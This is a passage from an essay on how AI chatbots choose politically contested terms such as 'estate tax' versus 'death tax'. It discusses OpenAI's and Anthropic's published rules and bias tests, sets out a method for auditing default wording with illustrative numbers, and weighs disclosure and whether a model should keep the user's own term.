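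OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also retired much of the detailed style guidance. This does not necessarily affect political wording. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights retired passages about traits such as curiosity, and he considers the old and new versions similar in practice.

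OpenAI has promised objectivity by default on political topics. Its *Intellectual freedom by design* sets the goal of helping people explore several perspectives instead of giving them a single answer. This mainly concerns content, so a reply can present three views of a tax while calling it by one side's name throughout.

A new subsection of the Spec explains how the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a person prefers. Someone who has written "death tax" for months might then get that term without asking for it, if the model treats the habit as a preference about wording. An outsider could test whether it does.

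Models also break their developers' rules. Anthropic acknowledges on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit of 16 models against three published sets of rules, concentrating on cases where a developer's own model grades the developer's models. This is a reasonable way to find inconsistencies, but it works poorly for contested terms, because a model that uses "estate tax" as the neutral name will probably also grade it as neutral.

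### What the companies' tests score

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 US political and cultural topics. Each topic has a neutral question, plus a mild question and an emotionally charged one from each side. On the southern border, the charged conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded", and the charged liberal one includes the phrase "racist border militarization". GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, graded the replies from 0 (no bias) to 1.

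The grader checks replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to answer without good reason. The older models scored 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the two GPT-5 models did about 30% better. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score a perfect zero. Charged liberal questions distorted the replies more than charged conservative ones.

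Two of the five faults come close to covering the use of one side's term, though none covers it directly. Replies lose marks for putting the user's phrasing in scare quotes, which OpenAI treats as dismissive, and for language that "mirrors and amplifies" the user's stance. If a user writes that the country is suffering an "invasion", a reply could lose marks either for adopting the word or for putting it in quotation marks. The safest reply describes border crossings in other words and does not remark on the change. The rubric is harder to apply to a milder term such as "death tax", because repeating it could count as amplifying the user's stance or simply as answering the question.

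OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political ones must be higher. In a one-week sample described in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same share applied to ChatGPT's replies, and all the bias were in those, 0.01% of the total would be roughly 0.17% of the political ones. That rate is still low, but it includes only bias that falls under the five faults.

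Users asked whom or what to vote for in 0.01% of the conversations in Anthropic's sample. Roughly 575 times as many conversations had some other political content, such as questions about the news or government services. A check on wording has to cover these ordinary requests, and a ban on voting advice would miss nearly all of them.

Anthropic's own test uses pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposite political sides. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives an example about the Affordable Care Act of 2010. A model grades whether the two replies are equally thorough and engaged. The test also covers how well the replies address opposing perspectives and how often the tested model refuses, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

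The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports that in the November 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. All three models now have successors, so the scores show how the method works more than how current products perform.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, including its own. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a subsample of 250 prompts. Their grades differed most for Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A model's score can therefore depend on which model grades its replies.

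There is also a dispute about what such tests reward. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's training favours answers the company considers neutral, which can include lines about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". It sees this as accommodating current political demands in the United States. Axios quotes Anthropic as conceding that political bias has no agreed definition.

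Paired tests have a more basic problem with vocabulary, which is that a model that uses the same political terms for everyone could get the same score as one that uses each side's preferred terms. Suppose a model writes two equally good replies about the 2010 health law, one for each side. They could count as even-handed if both called it "Obamacare", if both called it the "Affordable Care Act", or if each used the name its reader preferred. Counting the names in the replies would distinguish these cases, and it would take little extra work because the replies already exist.

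### How an outsider could audit default wording

Anyone with access to a chatbot can measure its default wording. The auditor picks something with two rival names and describes it without using either, for instance as "the US federal tax on property that passes to heirs when someone dies". Because a model's word choices vary, the auditor makes the same request for text about it several hundred times, each in a new conversation, and counts the replies that contain each name, both or neither.

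The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor asks a model for 500 news summaries in March and another 500 in September, after an update. In September the auditor also asks it for 500 letters to a newspaper, written as a farmer who opposes the tax.

| Request | "estate tax" only | "death tax" only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summary, March | 410 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| News summary, September | 340 | 10 | 60 | 90 |
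| Farmer's letter, September | 250 | 150 | 70 | 30 |

The share of summaries that avoid both terms rises from 4% in March to 18% in September, the same kind of avoidance that followed the AP's ban. An auditor who compared only the two terms would miss this, because among summaries that use just one of them, the share using "estate tax" barely changes, from 98% to 97%.

Of the letters that use only one of the terms, 62.5% use "estate tax". Whether the model is steering farmers depends on what they write without it. If opponents of the tax choose "death tax" in 80% of their own letters, the model is moving them a long way towards "estate tax", even though it uses "death tax" far more often in letters than in a news summary. An audit therefore needs human texts of the same kind for comparison, preferably from before ChatGPT's release.

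Five hundred replies to one request are also weak evidence about other ways of asking. It would be better to write 20 versions of the request and collect 25 replies to each. Replies to the same version tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information than independent ones. The loss is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of replies per version, and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same version. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 5.8, so 500 replies give about as much information as 86 independent ones. The margin of error around the 82% for "estate tax" in March would grow from about 3 percentage points to about 8. To reduce it, the auditor would need more versions, because collecting more replies to the same ones would hardly help.

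The auditor would repeat the count for each model and each update. Other languages need their own pairs of terms, chosen by people who know the local dispute, because a literal translation may not be politically charged. An auditor who uses only the developer interface could also miss the wording that most people get. Anthropic, for example, expects that someone who reaches Claude without a system prompt is probably a developer, and considers Claude's default behaviour inside products more important.

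In Törnberg and Schimmel's results, models seemed to treat a questioner with no stated politics as someone who wanted Democrats' answers, so a bare request may not reveal a neutral default. Part of the audit should therefore place the request in an ordinary setting, such as an office newsletter.

To measure mirroring, the auditor would also give the model drafts that already contain "death tax" or "estate tax", ask for a grammar check, and count how often it keeps each term. If the model removes "death tax" from 15% of drafts and "estate tax" from 1%, it is steering writers away from a term they had already chosen, and they may not notice.

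Rozado's phrase counts are the closest thing to such an audit so far, but they don't separate the choice of subject from the choice of words. An audit does not change a model's wording by itself, but it can supply the dated public record that the AP's readers had and chatbot users lack.

### Offering more than one wording

Developers could also make a model's wording more varied, which would counter homogenisation. A model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, an option with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T). If a model gives "estate tax" 90% and "death tax" 10% at a temperature of 1, the split becomes about 99 to 1 at 0.5 and 75 to 25 at 2.

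A low temperature can turn a model's moderate tendency to use one term into almost uniform wording. Raising the temperature is a crude remedy because it makes unlikely choices more common throughout the text, including in names, numbers and grammar. If a text switches between two names for a tax, readers may also think there are two taxes.

Asking for another suggestion may not produce a meaningfully different one. Jakesch and colleagues' assistant let users request another, but its suggestions still mostly supported one side. Switching products may not help either if different companies' models lean the same way, as they did in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment.

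A writing assistant could instead show the rival names together when a writer is about to choose one. For the tax on inherited wealth, it might list "estate tax" as the name in the tax code, "death tax" as the name its opponents promote, and a plain description. A list would encourage writers to ask which wording they want, which Bhat and colleagues' interviewees seldom did when shown a single suggestion. It would probably be most helpful to writers who don't know that the name is disputed.

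This argument is based on how people use such tools. None of the writing-assistant experiments tested the idea, because none offered rival names for the same thing. Lists also take time to read, and many people use an assistant to save time. Committed partisans would mostly pick their own side's name, so a list could protect them from a model's default name but would not bring the two sides' vocabularies closer.

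If the tool picks between terms at random, someone has to set the proportions. Equal shares would promote whichever term is rarer, while matching current usage would preserve any existing imbalance. For example, a model that matched the usage in the US news stories Merolla and colleagues searched would have written "undocumented" in about one in 30 texts about immigrants without legal status, and the word's supporters would be unlikely to have considered that neutral.

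### Labels on texts, tools and edits

Disclosure applies later, when AI-assisted text reaches the public. Parliaments are an obvious place to start because they control their own records, and Suvanto and colleagues found no declaration of AI use in any of the documents they flagged. Honest declarations by members would identify individual users, which detectors cannot do reliably.

An "AI-assisted" label would be of limited use because it covers both a spelling check and a model-written speech that the member had not read before delivering it. A more useful record would include the model, the date and the task, such as "summarised a report" or "drafted from notes". If an audit found that in September a model had begun to favour one name for a tax, researchers could use these records to check whether motions drafted with that model also began to favour that name that month, while other motions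 did not.

Members may not disclose that they used a language model, for fear of the kind of media attacks that Bárcena described in Mexico. If only bold or careless members disclose it, the labelled texts will not be representative of all the texts written with a model. A rule that applied to everyone and treated routine use as normal would probably produce better data than one designed to embarrass people.

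Labels are also unlikely to protect readers much. In the experiments on writing assistants, even warnings that a tool was biased did not reliably reduce its influence. A label on a finished speech gives readers less information than those warnings did. It does not identify which words came from the model or what the speaker would have written without it.

People who write with these tools may also know little about their wording rules. In an example from an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a hidden instruction forbids the word "delve", and a user asks whether the instructions contain it. The approved reply declines to answer, because "no" would be a lie and "yes" would reveal a confidential instruction. The same approach would presumably have applied to a hidden ban on "death tax", although OpenAI also wrote that a model must not quietly follow such instructions in a way that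 misleads the user, unless they are explicitly marked as confidential.

Anthropic lets operators keep their system prompts confidential, but Claude should admit that one exists if a user asks. The company argues that because it publishes the limits on what operators may do, the public can know the rules of the system without seeing each instruction. But someone using a newspaper's or a union's writing tool could learn that it has instructions without learning that they include a list of preferred political terms. An organisation could address this by publishing the list, as newsrooms do with their style guides.

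For writers, the most informative disclosure may be an ordinary tracked change. If the software shows "death tax" crossed out and "estate tax" in its place, they can see the change and reverse it with one click. A notice that "AI may affect your wording" gives them nothing to act on. Tracked changes work only when the writer began with a draft, because text that the model wrote from scratch has no earlier term to cross out.

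### One neutral term or the user's own

Developers still have to decide what a model should do when a user already uses one side's term. Always substituting a neutral term would reduce how much the model mirrors users, but it would make everyone's wording more uniform. If the model instead adopts the user's term, it preserves variety but also the division between the two sides.

Supporters of a single term can point out that it treats everyone alike. A Democrat and a Republican who ask about the same tax see it called by the same name, so they can at least tell that they are arguing about the same thing. Compliance is easy to audit because any other term is a breach. Using a single term may also keep the substance of answers steadier, given how far models' positions moved with the terms in POLI-SHIFT's questions.

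But the approach gives a few companies more power over political language than even the AP had. The AP's rule covered news copy, and local editors could overrule it, while a model's rule could affect private letters, school essays and speeches at once. Walker and colleagues' experiments suggest that users may also lose some of their allies' trust. And although sharing a word is much less than sharing an opinion, giving millions of people the same word is in some tension with Anthropic's concern about "a homogenization of views".

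The main argument for keeping the user's own term is that the user is the author. Someone who asks for a grammar check has not asked for changes to their political views, and replacing a term can alter the claim, as when "illegal immigrants" becomes "immigrants". In the new Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone really wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism". In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also says it wants AI that more people can help shape, which is consistent with letting users keep their own political words.

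The objection is that a model's answer, unlike a user's draft, sounds impartial. If someone asks why "the Kiev regime" deserves no weapons, a reply that adopts the phrase repeats the user's own judgement as if it were neutral. OpenAI allows a model to mirror a user's tone as long as its reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral. That would be a good compromise if models could reliably separate tone from substance, but most could not in Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' test.

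Some disputes, such as whether Russia "annexed" Crimea or Crimea "rejoined" Russia, have no term that both sides accept. "Took control of" avoids both words but leaves out whether Russia had any right to do so, which is what the dispute is about. If one side's term is also the more accurate one, using a blander substitute concedes something to the other side. Anthropic asks Claude for both factual accuracy and neutral terms, and in such cases Claude cannot fully provide both.

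A model can name both terms and attribute them, noting that Ukraine says "annexed" and Russia says "rejoined". This suits a news summary or an encyclopedia article but would be absurd in a two-line email. Writers would probably delete it there, as local editors discarded the AP's longer substitutes for "illegal immigrant".

The best policy probably depends on the task. When a model edits a person's own draft, there is a strong argument for keeping the writer's term and raising a query if it makes a sentence false. When the model answers a question in its own voice, it has better reason to use a plain description or give both names once, and to keep the content the same whichever term the user chose. The choice is harder when the model drafts from scratch. A farmer who asks for a letter against the tax has taken a side but may never have thought about what to call it, and whichever name the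 model picks will go out under the farmer's signature. The model could ask which name the farmer prefers, though this adds a question before the letter is done.
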